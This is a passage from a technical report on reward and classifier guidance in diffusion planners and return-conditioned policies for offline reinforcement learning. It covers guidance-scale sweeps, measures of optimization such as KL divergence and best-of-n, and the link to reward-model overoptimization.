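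A separate network J predicts a plan's total reward from a noisy version of the plan. At each denoising step, the diffusion model proposes a mean μ and a covariance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner plan. Diffuser shifts the mean along the gradient of the predicted return before it samples:

$$\tau_{\text{next}} \sim \mathcal N\bigl(\mu + \lambda\,\Sigma\,\nabla J(\mu),\ \Sigma\bigr).$$

Papers on planners often write this scale as ω, but this report keeps λ because the scale multiplies a reward. After each denoising step, Diffuser overwrites the first state in the plan with the robot's actual state. The robot executes only the first action of the finished plan, and Diffuser then plans again from the robot's new state.

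The rule comes from treating the exponential of the return as the probability that a trajectory is optimal, which makes the target the tilted distribution with λ = 1. Janner and colleagues used λ = 0.1 on all tasks except one, where they used 0.0001. They had to lower the scale when they shortened the plans, for instance to 0.001 for four-step plans with a simulated running robot. Diffuser therefore runs below the scale that theory prescribes, whereas image models mostly run above it. Diffuser's guidance isn't necessarily weak, since the effect of λ depends on the units of the reward.

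Janner and colleagues also tested a conventional trajectory optimizer that used their trained diffusion model, Diffuser, as its model of the environment. It performed no better than random, while guided sampling with Diffuser averaged 77.5 on nine locomotion tasks. Performance therefore depended heavily on how the search used the model.

### The guidance gap

Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, point out that Diffuser's return predictor learns the wrong quantity for exact guidance. Diffuser trains it by squared error, so the best it can do is output the average return of the finished plans that could still emerge from a noisy one. Exact guidance needs the logarithm of an average exponential. At λ = 1, the guidance gap is the distance between the two gradients:

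$$\Delta(\tau) = \bigl\|\nabla\log\mathbb E\bigl[e^{J}\,\big|\,\tau\bigr] - \nabla\,\mathbb E\bigl[J\,\big|\,\tau\bigr]\bigr\|.$$

Suppose a noisy plan can still turn into a good plan with a return of 3 or a poor one with a return of 0, and let p be the probability of the good plan. The average return is 3p, which rises at a constant rate of 3 as p increases. The exact term is log(1 − p + pe³), which rises at a rate of 6.6 when p = 0.1 and 1.05 when p = 0.9. Diffuser's guide therefore pushes too weakly when good plans are unlikely and too strongly when they are likely.

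Lee and Choi stress that the average never exceeds the exact term. But guidance uses slopes rather than values, and the example shows that a slope can be wrong in either direction. For Gaussian data and a quadratic reward, a perfect squared-error predictor pushes too hard, which is the same error the one-particle plug-in estimate makes on average.

They also argue that the gap can grow as √d, where d is the number of values in the plan. Their proof writes the gap as the length of the average E[δε] divided by the noise level, where ε is a vector of d independent noise values and δ is a number that depends on the return. Although ε has a length of about √d, the average of δε can be much shorter. The squared length of that average cannot exceed the average of δ², so the gap grows as √d only if the average of δ² grows at least in proportion to d. That is plausible if a longer plan adds more uncertain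 rewards, but not if the extra dimensions have no effect on the return.

### Plans that pass through walls

In a maze, an off-manifold plan is easy to recognize because it passes through a wall. Lee and Choi try to prevent such plans by projecting them back toward recorded behaviour. At each step, their method estimates the finished plan, finds the 5 to 20 recorded trajectories most similar to it, and adds noise to them to match the current noise level. It then replaces the plan with the nearest point in the low-dimensional space that these neighbours span. A plan for the largest maze contains 1,536 numbers, but after projection it can vary in at most 20 directions.

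To test the method, they drew several plans for each random pair of start and goal, and counted the pair as a failure if any of the plans crossed a wall:

| Plans per pair | Diffuser | Diffuser with projection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 35% |
| 20 | 62% | 35% |
| 30 | 66% | 38% |

The share of individual plans that cross walls must be lower than these rates. If every plan had the same independent chance of failing, a 50% failure rate with 10 plans would imply 87.5% with 30. The observed 66% suggests that failures cluster on difficult pairs. With projection, the rate hardly rises between 10 and 30 plans, so the remaining failures probably come from pairs for which bad plans are common.

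The experiment is weaker evidence about the guidance gap because the planner didn't follow the gradient of a return. It received only a start and a goal, which Diffuser imposes by overwriting the corresponding states. The wall crossings therefore probably reflect errors in the base distribution. Guidance away from the walls didn't help much. When Lee and Choi added a penalty for approaching the walls and tuned its scale, the failure rates were still 49% with 10 plans and 61% with 30.

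Projection also improved scores. In the largest maze, it raised Diffuser's score from 123.0 to 151.9. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze, Lee and Choi used a hierarchical planner that first proposes subgoals and then plans the movements between them. Without projection, the subgoals often required the robot to walk through walls. Projection raised the average score from 55.3 to 86.7.

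But the size of the AntMaze gain depends on the baseline. For one of the large mazes, Lee and Choi report 46.0 for the hierarchical planner without projection and 82.0 with it. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) list a published score of 83.6 for the same kind of planner without projection.

The locomotion tasks are more informative about return guidance, because Diffuser does follow the return gradient there. Projection raised the average score from 77.5 to 82.8. Lee and Choi also measured the error between each planned next state and the state the simulator would produce. Projection reduced this error on all nine datasets, from 0.829 to 0.506 where it was largest. But Lee and Choi chose the guidance scale from a list of six values and took Diffuser's scores from its original paper, so part of the improvement in scores may come from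 a different scale.

### Sweeps of the guidance scale

None of these comparisons varies the guidance scale alone. Janner and colleagues report no sweep, and Ajay and colleagues say only that they chose w between 1.2 and 1.8 for each task. Smaller studies do report sweeps, and several find that performance rises and then falls.

In *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the planner uses CFG to propose subgoals. As the guidance scale increased, performance on four representative tasks rose and then fell. The best scale was about 3 for locomotion and 5 for manipulation. The paper attributes the decline to subgoals that the robot cannot reach. It also says that strong guidance may leave too few alternative routes in large spaces.

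*Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a policy guided by weights that favour valuable actions. Scales of 10 or 15 generally worked best, scales below 5 were too weak, and performance dropped above 20. The paper also attributes the drop to samples outside the training distribution. This explanation fits the curves in both papers, but a fall in return does not by itself show that the plans left that distribution. The optimal scales cannot be compared across papers because the guides differ.

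*Trajectory Generation, Control, and Safety with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) gives exact success rates for guidance by a learned value function:

| Guidance scale | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 51% |
| 0.0005 | 58% |
| 0.001 | 65% |
| 0.01 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 54% |

Each rate comes from 100 random targets and starting conditions, so chance moves it by about five percentage points. The drop from 65% to 47% is probably real, but the partial recovery at 0.1 is small enough to be due to chance.

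*MetaDiffuser* (2023) varied the guidance scale w from 1.2 to 2.0 on six tasks and found no clear trend. On the walking task, the average return stayed between 363 and 375, with a reported spread of 25 to 31 at each scale. The sweep covered a narrow range of scales, so it provides little evidence about strong guidance.

The sampler can also change the scale at which performance starts to fall. In *Analytic Energy-Guided Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a scale of 0.1 performed better than no guidance, but performance dropped quickly above that. Rescaling the guidance during sampling largely prevented the drop. As with the corrections for images, this suggests that the objective is not the only cause of the decline. But rescaling may also reduce the optimization pressure at a given nominal scale, in which case the planner would tolerate a higher nominal scale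 but no more optimization than before.

Ajay and colleagues also make the Decision Diffuser's plans less varied without changing the guidance scale. They multiply the variance of the noise added during sampling by a factor between 0 and 1. On one locomotion dataset, the score was 107.1 with the full variance, 111.8 with half of it and 104.3 with none. Less randomness made high-return plans more consistent, but removing it entirely lowered the return.

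### Selecting among unguided plans

A planner can also seek higher returns through best-of-n sampling, with a critic trained to predict returns choosing among unguided plans. Lu and colleagues compared this approach, with 50 plans as the default, with both kinds of guidance. These are average scores, with the same spacing between planned states for all four methods in each row:

| Tasks | No guidance | Classifier guidance | CFG | Selection |
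|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | 37.2 | 107.4 | 93.5 | 163.6 |
| AntMaze | 68.3 | 71.3 | 50.6 | 83.2 |
| Kitchen | 52.0 | 59.9 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Adroit hand | 60.9 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 69.5 |

Selection did best or tied for best everywhere in this table. It can still favour plans the critic overrates, but it chooses only among plans the base model would have produced anyway, whereas guidance can construct a plan the base model would almost never produce.

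CFG did worse than no guidance on AntMaze, even though Lu and colleagues tuned w between 1 and 6 and the return target between 0.5 and 1.5. They suspect the fixed target caused this, because the return still available changes during a task. A target that is reasonable at the start may be unreachable after the robot takes a wrong turn. They also found that always setting the target to 1, the top recorded return, could produce unrealistic or unstable plans.

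Guidance has an advantage when good behaviour is rare in the data. If only one plan in a thousand is good, 50 samples will usually contain no good plan for selection to choose. Most of the Kitchen recordings are far from optimal, and at a different spacing CFG scored 88.6 on Kitchen against 81.3 for selection. Lu and colleagues therefore propose that selection is better when the data contain many near-optimal trajectories.

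Careful tuning can also narrow the difference. On the Adroit tasks, which involve a robotic hand, Lu and colleagues tried 35 combinations of target and guidance scale for the Decision Diffuser on each task. With the best combination for each task, its average score was 71.2, slightly above the 69.5 from selection. But finding the best combination this way requires trials in the environment, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

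### Return targets near the best recorded return

A policy that is given a target return can be tested by plotting the return it achieves against the target. Chen and colleagues did this for the Decision Transformer in 2021 and found that the two were strongly correlated. They also reported some extrapolation beyond the best return in the training data, for example in the Atari game Seaquest.

Later tests gave less favourable results. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) report that the return achieved by policies of this kind typically follows the target up to about the best return in the data, then drops sharply if the target goes higher. This matters because users often want better behaviour than the data contain, and the obvious way to request it is to raise the target.

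They compared the Decision Transformer with RvS (reinforcement learning via supervised learning), which uses a simpler network. RvS takes the current state and the average reward required per remaining step as input. For example, a request for 3,000 more points over 1,000 steps becomes 3. The network then outputs an action without considering earlier states.

On walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, RvS handled high target returns when it was trained on the medium dataset, which comes from a policy about a third as good as an expert. It also did so when half the training data came from an expert. When it was trained on the medium-replay dataset, which contains everything the medium policy did during its own training, the return it achieved dropped quickly once the target passed a certain point. Most trajectories in that dataset have low returns, so the network has few high-return examples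 to learn from.

The network's design adds to the problem. RvS feeds the state and the target into the same layers, so an unfamiliar target affects the whole calculation. Because its ReLU units produce outputs made of straight-line pieces, each action value continues along a straight line as the target rises far beyond the training range, whether or not the resulting movement makes sense.

### Stable because the target has little effect

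The Decision Transformer did not collapse on the same data. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this was because it receives the state and the target as separate tokens. Its attention layers can give an unfamiliar target almost no weight, so the model can still predict a reasonable action from the states.

They tested this with a variant called DT-Concat, which joins the state and the target into one token at each step, so the network can't easily use the state without the target. DT-Concat's achieved return depended strongly on the target and degraded quickly once the target left the range of the data.

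The test supports their explanation, though it does not measure how much weight the original model gave to the target. If the target has little effect on the actions, raising it adds little optimization pressure, so a flat curve does not show that the policy can withstand strong optimization.

Stability also doesn't guarantee a high return. When Nguyen and colleagues conditioned both policies on an expert's return on walker2d medium-replay, the Decision Transformer, which had the flatter curve, averaged 53.4 and RvS averaged 54.0.

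### Training a policy for out-of-range targets

RvS can learn similar stability if training includes excessive targets. Nguyen and colleagues take the trajectories with the top 5% of returns and raise their targets by a random amount, so that each new target is at least as high as the best recorded return. They then train the network to output the recorded actions for these raised targets, which teaches it to respond to any very high target with the best behaviour it has seen.

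Their full method, ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning (CWBC), combines this conservative regularizer with a weighting that makes high-return trajectories more common in training. They scored the policies with the expert's return as the target:

| Dataset | RvS | RvS with CWBC | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 |
| halfcheetah medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
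| halfcheetah medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 |
| Average of nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 |

Without the correction, asking for expert performance on halfcheetah medium-replay produced behaviour no better than random. On the medium dataset for the same robot, the weighting alone, which puts more emphasis on good data, lowered the score from 16.2 to 4.0, while the regularizer alone raised it to 40.7. The collapse there thus came mainly from how the network responds to high targets.

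The regularizer has to train the network to copy good behaviour. When Nguyen and colleagues applied it to every trajectory instead of the top 5%, the network performed poorly on walker2d medium-replay, because it learned to take the actions from bad trajectories when conditioned on high returns.

The best cap on the target return varies by dataset. On walker2d, RvS performed best at 80% of the maximum return for the medium dataset and at 100% for the other two. Capping the target at the best recorded return also rules out improving on the data. On the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, CWBC achieved returns well above the best recorded return when given targets five times as high as that record.

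### Which out-of-range targets are achievable?

A requested return can exceed every recorded return and still be achievable, because a planner can combine parts of different trajectories. Ajay and colleagues trained the Decision Diffuser on 500 trajectories from point A to point B and 500 from B to point C. Starting at A, it generated nearly straight paths to C. No recorded trajectory had followed such a path, although each small piece of it resembled recorded behaviour.

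The Decision Diffuser plans only states, and a second network predicts the action that leads from each state to the next. Ajay and colleagues warn that this network can give wrong actions if consecutive states don't resemble the training data. A plan with a high predicted return may then earn little when executed.

*Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan et al., 2023) analyses the general problem of asking a conditional diffusion model for a given reward. It assumes that the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace and that a learned reward model labels most of them. Under these assumptions, it bounds the difference between the requested reward and the average true reward of the samples. This bound depends on how accurate the learned reward is, how far the request shifts the samples from the data, and how much true reward the samples lose by leaving the subspace.

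A small calculation shows how these effects differ. Suppose the learned and true rewards are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. Requesting a learned reward of a gives an average true reward of 0.9a. The shortfall grows from 0.1 at a = 1 to 0.4 at a = 4, but higher requests still give a higher average true reward. Now suppose higher requests also push samples out of the subspace, which lowers the average true reward by 0.1a², to 0.9a − 0.1a². It then peaks at about 2.0 when a = 4.5 and returns to zero when a = 9.

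In this model, an imperfect reward by itself only makes optimization less efficient, and actual return falls because optimization moves outside the training data. Real rewards may not be linear, so an inaccurate reward model can also cause a fall by itself.

### Requests that select for luck

High targets can fail even when they are well within the range of returns in the data and the model is perfect. In a stochastic environment, some recorded trajectories got a high return through luck. Conditioning on that return selects the actions that preceded the lucky outcome, but it can't make that outcome happen again.

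Suppose an agent can take a safe option that always pays 5, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. If the target return is 5, every matching trajectory comes from the safe option, so the agent takes it and earns 5. If the target is 10, every matching trajectory comes from a winning gamble, so the agent always gambles and earns 1 on average. More data would not help, because the conditional distribution is already exact.

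Reward guidance has the same problem when it tilts whole trajectories, since a trajectory includes the outcomes of chance events as well as the agent's choices. If half the recorded agents gambled, the exact tilted distribution gives these results:

| λ | Share that gamble | Return in the plans | Return achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.22 | 37.5% | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.44 | 50% | 7.0 | 3.0 |
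| 1 | 94% | 9.7 | 1.3 |

The planned return rises steadily because the tilt makes winning more common in the plans. The actual chance of winning the gamble is still one in ten, so the achieved return peaks at λ = 0.22 and then falls. The error is in treating the gamble's outcome as something the agent can choose; the reward and the sampler are both correct.

Closing the guidance gap would not help, since the table already assumes exact guidance. A critic that predicts the average return from the current state and action would avoid the mistake, because it would rate the gamble at 1 and the safe option at 5.

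*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes the failure for return-conditioned policies. Its method groups trajectories independently of chance events, then conditions on each group's average return. In the example, winning and losing gambles would fall into one group with an average of 1, and a policy asked for a return of 5 would choose the safe option. The D4RL locomotion tasks provide little evidence about this problem, because their simulators are deterministic once an episode has started.

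## How much optimization does a given guidance scale apply?

A guidance scale of 2 can apply slight optimization pressure in one model and extreme pressure in another, because its effect depends on the reward, the prompt and the base distribution. Comparisons therefore need a measure based on the samples rather than the scale. Two suitable measures are how rarely the base distribution produces samples with rewards as high, and the KL divergence of the guided distribution from the base distribution.

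### Bits of optimization

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures a process by the size of the target it hits. Take the outcome x that the process produced, find the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

$$\text{bits}(x) = -\log_2 \Pr_{x'\sim p}\bigl[\,r(x') \ge r(x)\,\bigr].$$

If only one in 1,024 unguided images has a reward as high as a guided image's, the guided image reflects 10 bits of optimization. Each additional bit halves that fraction.

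The baseline p gives each outcome's probability without optimization. For guidance, the natural baseline is the base distribution. Random pixels would be a poor choice because almost no random grid of pixels looks like anything, so even an unguided photograph of a fox would count as a huge number of bits of optimization, nearly all of them due to the model's training.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several proposals of this kind, and one commenter there objects that the baseline exists only in the observer's mind. A reply gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, a tidy room counts as 11 bits of optimization, and an experimenter can check the baseline by setting up the same room without the robot. An experimenter can do the same for a generative model by running it with the guide switched off,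 so this objection matters little here.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gets one figure for a whole process by averaging the bits over its possible outcomes. Without ties, an unguided sampler averages about 1.44 bits (exactly 1 nat) rather than zero, because half of its samples rank in the top half, a quarter rank in the top quarter, and so on.

A ranking also ignores the size of the reward. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same credit whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. One proposed fix subtracts the worst possible reward from every reward, then replaces the share of outcomes with the share of the baseline's average reward that those outcomes contribute. Suppose rewards of 0, 5 and 10 are equally likely. The top outcome contributes two-thirds of the average reward, so reaching it counts as 0.58 bits of optimization instead of 1.58.

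This repair is fragile because adding an outcome that never occurs, but would have a reward of −1,000, means the same achievement again measures 1.58 bits. By the post's own definition, the value approaches Yudkowsky's original count, rather than falling arbitrarily low as the post describes. Another proposal in the post, from Wentworth, makes bits proportional to utility, so doubling every reward doubles the measured optimization. Wentworth's measure therefore depends on the units of reward, as λ does.

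Guidance follows a gradient, and Manheim (2019) points out in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* that a search of this kind can examine one small region very finely and miss a much better region elsewhere. He doubts that Yudkowsky's measure captures which of two such searches is more powerful. He adds that a long search doesn't necessarily produce an extreme result.

Measuring finished samples only by their rank within the base distribution avoids part of this problem. This measures optimization power, regardless of how much computation produced the samples. A guided run of 50 steps may produce an image that would take a million unguided attempts to match, and the measure reflects the million attempts.

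### KL divergence from the base distribution

Hilton and Gao (2022), in *Measuring Goodhart's Law*, an article from OpenAI, use KL divergence to measure how much optimization a process has done. Their simplest example draws from the base distribution p until a sample lands in some set S. The result is the base distribution restricted to S. If a single draw has probability p(S) of landing in S, every outcome in S becomes 1/p(S) times as probable as before. The logarithm of this factor is the same throughout S, so its average is

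$$\mathrm{KL} = -\log p(S).$$

Suppose S contains the outcomes that pass a test, with all passes ranked equally and above all failures. The share of base outcomes ranked at least as high as a pass is then p(S), so Yudkowsky's measure equals the KL divergence. If p(S) = 1/1,024, both are 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. If instead no outcomes in S are tied, most of them rank above the threshold, so Yudkowsky's measure rises to an average of 11.44 bits, while the KL divergence remains 10 bits.

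The measures differ more when a process loses variety without gaining reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) uses a small example with five outputs, which have probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three are valid. A process that samples from the base distribution restricted to valid outputs applies 1 bit of optimization by either measure. A process that always returns the first output also produces only valid outputs, so it still applies 1 bit by rank, but its KL divergence is 3.3 bits.

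Dymetman proves that, of all distributions that contain only valid outputs, the restricted distribution is the closest to the base in KL divergence. The other 2.3 bits come from a loss of variety that did not increase the reward. An image model that collapses onto a few template images can likewise have a high KL divergence without a correspondingly high reward.

KL divergence is useful for measuring guidance because it is zero when guidance changes nothing and does not require ranking outcomes. Not needing a ranking matters for CFG, which has no explicit reward to rank samples by. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warn in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that changes unrelated to the reward can raise KL divergence, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially at low KL divergence.

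### How KL divergence grows with λ

For the exact tilted distribution, log(p_λ/p) equals λr − log Z. Averaging this over the tilted distribution gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\lambda) = \lambda\,m(\lambda) - \log Z(\lambda),$$

where m(λ) is the average reward under the tilt. The derivative of log Z is m(λ), whose own derivative, as noted earlier, is V(λ), the variance of the reward under the tilt. It follows that

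$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{d\lambda} = m + \lambda V - m = \lambda\,V(\lambda).$$

Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, prove this identity for robot policies tilted toward actions that a learned critic rates highly. It also appears in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), and *BRAT* (2026) derives KL divergence as an integral of the reward variance. In the notation used here, that integral is

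$$\mathrm{KL}(\lambda)=\int_0^\lambda \tau\,V(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

When λ is small, the variance stays close to its value under the base distribution, so KL divergence grows roughly as λ². At larger λ, the growth depends on how the variance changes.

The simplest case is a standard normal base distribution in which the reward is x itself. Multiplying exp(−x²/2) by exp(λx) and completing the square gives another normal distribution, with mean λ and variance 1. Since the variance never changes, KL(λ) = λ²/2. Doubling the scale therefore quadruples the KL divergence at every level:

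| λ | Mean reward | KL (nats) | KL (bits) | Yudkowsky's measure, average bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 11.5 | 15.6 |

For an exact tilt, KL divergence can't exceed Yudkowsky's average. Tilting multiplies the probability of an outcome by some factor, and the probability of every better outcome by at least as much. If outcomes at least as good as this one make up a share u of the base distribution, the factor can't exceed 1/u, or their combined probability would exceed 1. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor, so it can't exceed the average logarithm of 1/u, which is Yudkowsky's average.

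Many rewards have a maximum, and then KL divergence may level off. Take the earlier model that gives 10% of its images a reward of 1 and the rest a reward of 0. The standard deviation σ of this reward is 0.3. The last column shows what a normal reward with the same standard deviation would give, which is λ²σ²/2:

| λ | Share rewarded | KL (nats) | Normal reward with the same σ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
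| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 69% | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 98% | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| 12 | 99.99% | 2.30 | 6.48 |

Doubling λ from 6 to 12 adds only 0.15 nats of KL divergence, because nearly all the images already have the reward at λ = 6. As λ grows, the divergence approaches 2.30 nats, which is its value when only the rewarded tenth is kept.

For rewards of this pass-or-fail kind, Dymetman suggests replacing the opaque scale with the share of outputs that should pass. If a share A passes under the base distribution, reaching a share μ requires

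$$\lambda = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{1-A}{A}.$$

For half the outputs to pass, λ must be 2.2 when A is 10% and 6.9 when A is 0.1%. If λ were 2.2 when A is 0.1%, more than 99% of outputs would still fail.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

A count of attempts is easier to picture than a number of nats. In best-of-n sampling, let u be the share of base samples with a lower reward than the winner. With no selection and no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Selecting the best of n gives it the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, under which the average of log u is −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore

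$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \log n + (n-1)\Bigl(-\frac1n\Bigr) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 19 this is almost exactly 2 nats, the same as λ = 2 in the normal example. Matching the 8 nats at λ = 4 takes about 8,100 samples. Hilton and Gao give roughly 60,000 samples for 10 nats, the equivalent of λ = 4.5.

People often use "n bits of optimization" to mean taking the best of 2ⁿ samples. By this shorthand, the best of 1,024 samples is 10 bits, but the measures give slightly different values. The KL divergence is 8.6 bits, and Yudkowsky's measure averages 10.8 bits.

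Two methods with the same KL divergence can produce different rewards, and which one looks stronger depends on the measure. At 2 nats, the tilted normal has an average reward of 2, while the best of 19 averages about 1.84. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the tilt achieves the highest average reward possible for its KL divergence. But best-of-19 is more consistent, with a standard deviation of about 0.53 instead of 1, and it beats a fresh unguided sample 95% of the time, against 92% for the tilt.

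*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that the two methods rarely match exactly. For single outputs with distinct rewards, the distributions are identical only if the shortfall below the maximum reward follows an exponential distribution with the right scale. A normally distributed reward has no maximum, so it can't meet this condition. The yardstick therefore translates an amount of KL divergence, but it doesn't predict which samples guidance will produce.

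The formula overestimates the KL divergence when samples can tie in reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound in general, although earlier work often treated it as exact. Its example is a model with two equally likely outputs, which have rewards of 0 and 1. However large n becomes, best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 2 nats at n = 19 and keeps growing. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs and gives conditions under which it is exact. An image reward with fine gradations should have few ties, but a check that an image contains a certain word has only two possible results, so it produces many.

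KL divergence is also a poor basis for comparing how much different methods optimize. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning of language models used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same stage of optimization. They conclude that KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of one method but not for ranking different methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n.

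Guidance can also move the distribution further from the base than its average reward requires. In the earlier Gaussian calculation, the one-particle sampler ran at a nominal λ of 1 and ended 5.8 nats from the base distribution. An exact tilt with λ = 4.5 reaches the same average reward at only 4.4 nats. The extra 1.4 nats arise because the one-particle sampler overshoots the best point, and a sample beyond that point has no higher reward than a more probable sample the same distance short of it.

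### Why the scale alone is not a measure

For a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence of the exact tilt is λ²σ²/2. Measuring the reward in hundredths of its old unit multiplies σ by 100, so the same λ produces 10,000 times the KL divergence.

The prompt changes σ even if the reward model stays the same. Suppose the rewards of images for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, and those for a less specific prompt have a standard deviation of 2. At λ = 2, guidance applies 0.5 nats of optimization for the first prompt and 8 nats for the second. This is equivalent to choosing the best of about 3 images for the first prompt and the best of about 8,100 for the second.

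A partial solution is to express λ in units of the base distribution's variation. Gao and colleagues similarly shift rewards to average zero under the starting model and rescale the reward that stands in for human judgement to a variance of 1. For guidance, the corresponding quantity is λσ, which does not depend on the units.

A result from Mroueh supports this scaling. If the base distribution's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain in average reward is at most

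$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The normal example reaches this limit exactly, so a KL divergence of 2 nats gives a gain of two standard deviations. With heavier tails, the same KL divergence can give a larger gain.

But λσ doesn't capture the shape of the reward distribution. In the example with 10% rewarded images, the normal formula gave less than half the true KL divergence at λ = 3 and almost three times the true value at λ = 12. The formula works best for small λ, before the tilt has changed the variance much.

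For classifier guidance and CFG, the implied reward is log p(y|x), so its units are fixed, but its spread still depends on the request. In the extreme case, where classes never overlap, the exact target is the same at every positive w. With 1,000 equally common classes, that target is about 10 bits from the unconditional distribution and 0 bits from the conditional distribution at w = 1. A user who raises w from 2 to 20 is therefore not requesting any more optimization, even though a real CFG sampler would push the images much harder.

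Dong and colleagues address the same problem in robotics by fixing a KL budget and adjusting λ, the weight on the critic, to fit it. They show why a fixed λ is risky when the critic makes errors. If those errors never exceed ε, the KL divergence between the policy tilted by the true values and the one tilted by the critic's estimates is at most 2λε nats. Lowering λ reduces this bound but also sacrifices improvement when the critic's estimates are accurate.

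Across 50 simulated tasks with recorded data, the budgeted method succeeded 68% of the time, against 46% for the best alternative. On one manipulation task, two methods with a fixed scale fell from above 80% success to near zero during training, while the budgeted method remained stable. These results are indirect evidence about guidance, because the method fine-tunes the policy instead of steering a frozen model. The best budget varied between tasks, so it still needs tuning even though it is expressed in a meaningful unit.

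### Bits implied by a return target

A return target is easier to convert, because it picks out a set of trajectories. If one trajectory in 1,024 from the base distribution earns at least the target, sampling the base distribution restricted to those trajectories applies 10 bits of optimization. For returns with a normal distribution, the cost rises faster than the target:

| Target, in standard deviations above the mean | Share of base trajectories that reach it | Bits |
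|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 14.9 |

These figures treat all trajectories that reach the target as equally good. Many policies instead condition on one particular return, and then the measures can give different values. If one trajectory in 1,024 earns exactly the requested return and one in 64 earns at least that much, the optimization is 10 bits by KL divergence but only 6 bits by ranking.

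KL divergence and rank differ most for low returns. If one base trajectory in 1,024 earns the lowest possible return, requesting that return produces a KL divergence of 10 bits. Measured by rank, the same request applies 0 bits of optimization, because every base trajectory does at least as well. The request moves the output far from the base distribution without optimizing for a high return. When returns vary continuously, any exact value has probability zero, so the conversion to bits must use a range of returns or a minimum return.

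A target that the base distribution never reaches corresponds to infinitely many bits, because the share of the distribution that reaches it is zero. The network still produces some action when given such a target, but that action may not be optimized at all. RvS, for example, fell to the level of random behaviour.

The amount of optimization also depends on the base distribution. Selecting the best of 1,000 recorded trajectories takes about 10 bits, and no finite number of bits is enough to get a better one from that set. But a planner that combines pieces of those recordings may sometimes produce a better trajectory even without guidance, and reaching that level then takes a finite number of bits relative to the planner's unguided output.

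Even when the figure is finite, it measures the optimization requested, which may differ from the optimization achieved. In the earlier gambling example, 5% of recorded trajectories earned the top return of 10, so requesting that return amounts to 4.3 bits. By Yudkowsky's measure, the returns the agent then achieves average only 0.43 bits, less than the 0.65 bits of the recorded behaviour.

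## Is this the same effect as reward-model overoptimization?

Guidance toward an imperfect reward can cause the same effect as reward-model overoptimization, and in one simple case both follow the same formula. But the effect requires a particular kind of error in the reward. A faulty sampler can also make quality rise and then fall as guidance increases, even when the reward is perfect, so a peak in quality across guidance scales is not enough to identify overoptimization.

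### Gold and proxy rewards

Gao and colleagues made the standard measurements of reward-model overoptimization in 2022, using language models. Asking people for ratings at every level of optimization would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 pairs of answers, counting the answer with the higher gold reward in each pair as better. They then optimized a language model against one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy and gold rewards.

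The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gain in gold reward well:

$$\text{best-of-}n:\ d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\ d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constant α describes the initial rise and β the downward bend, and each method has its own values. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

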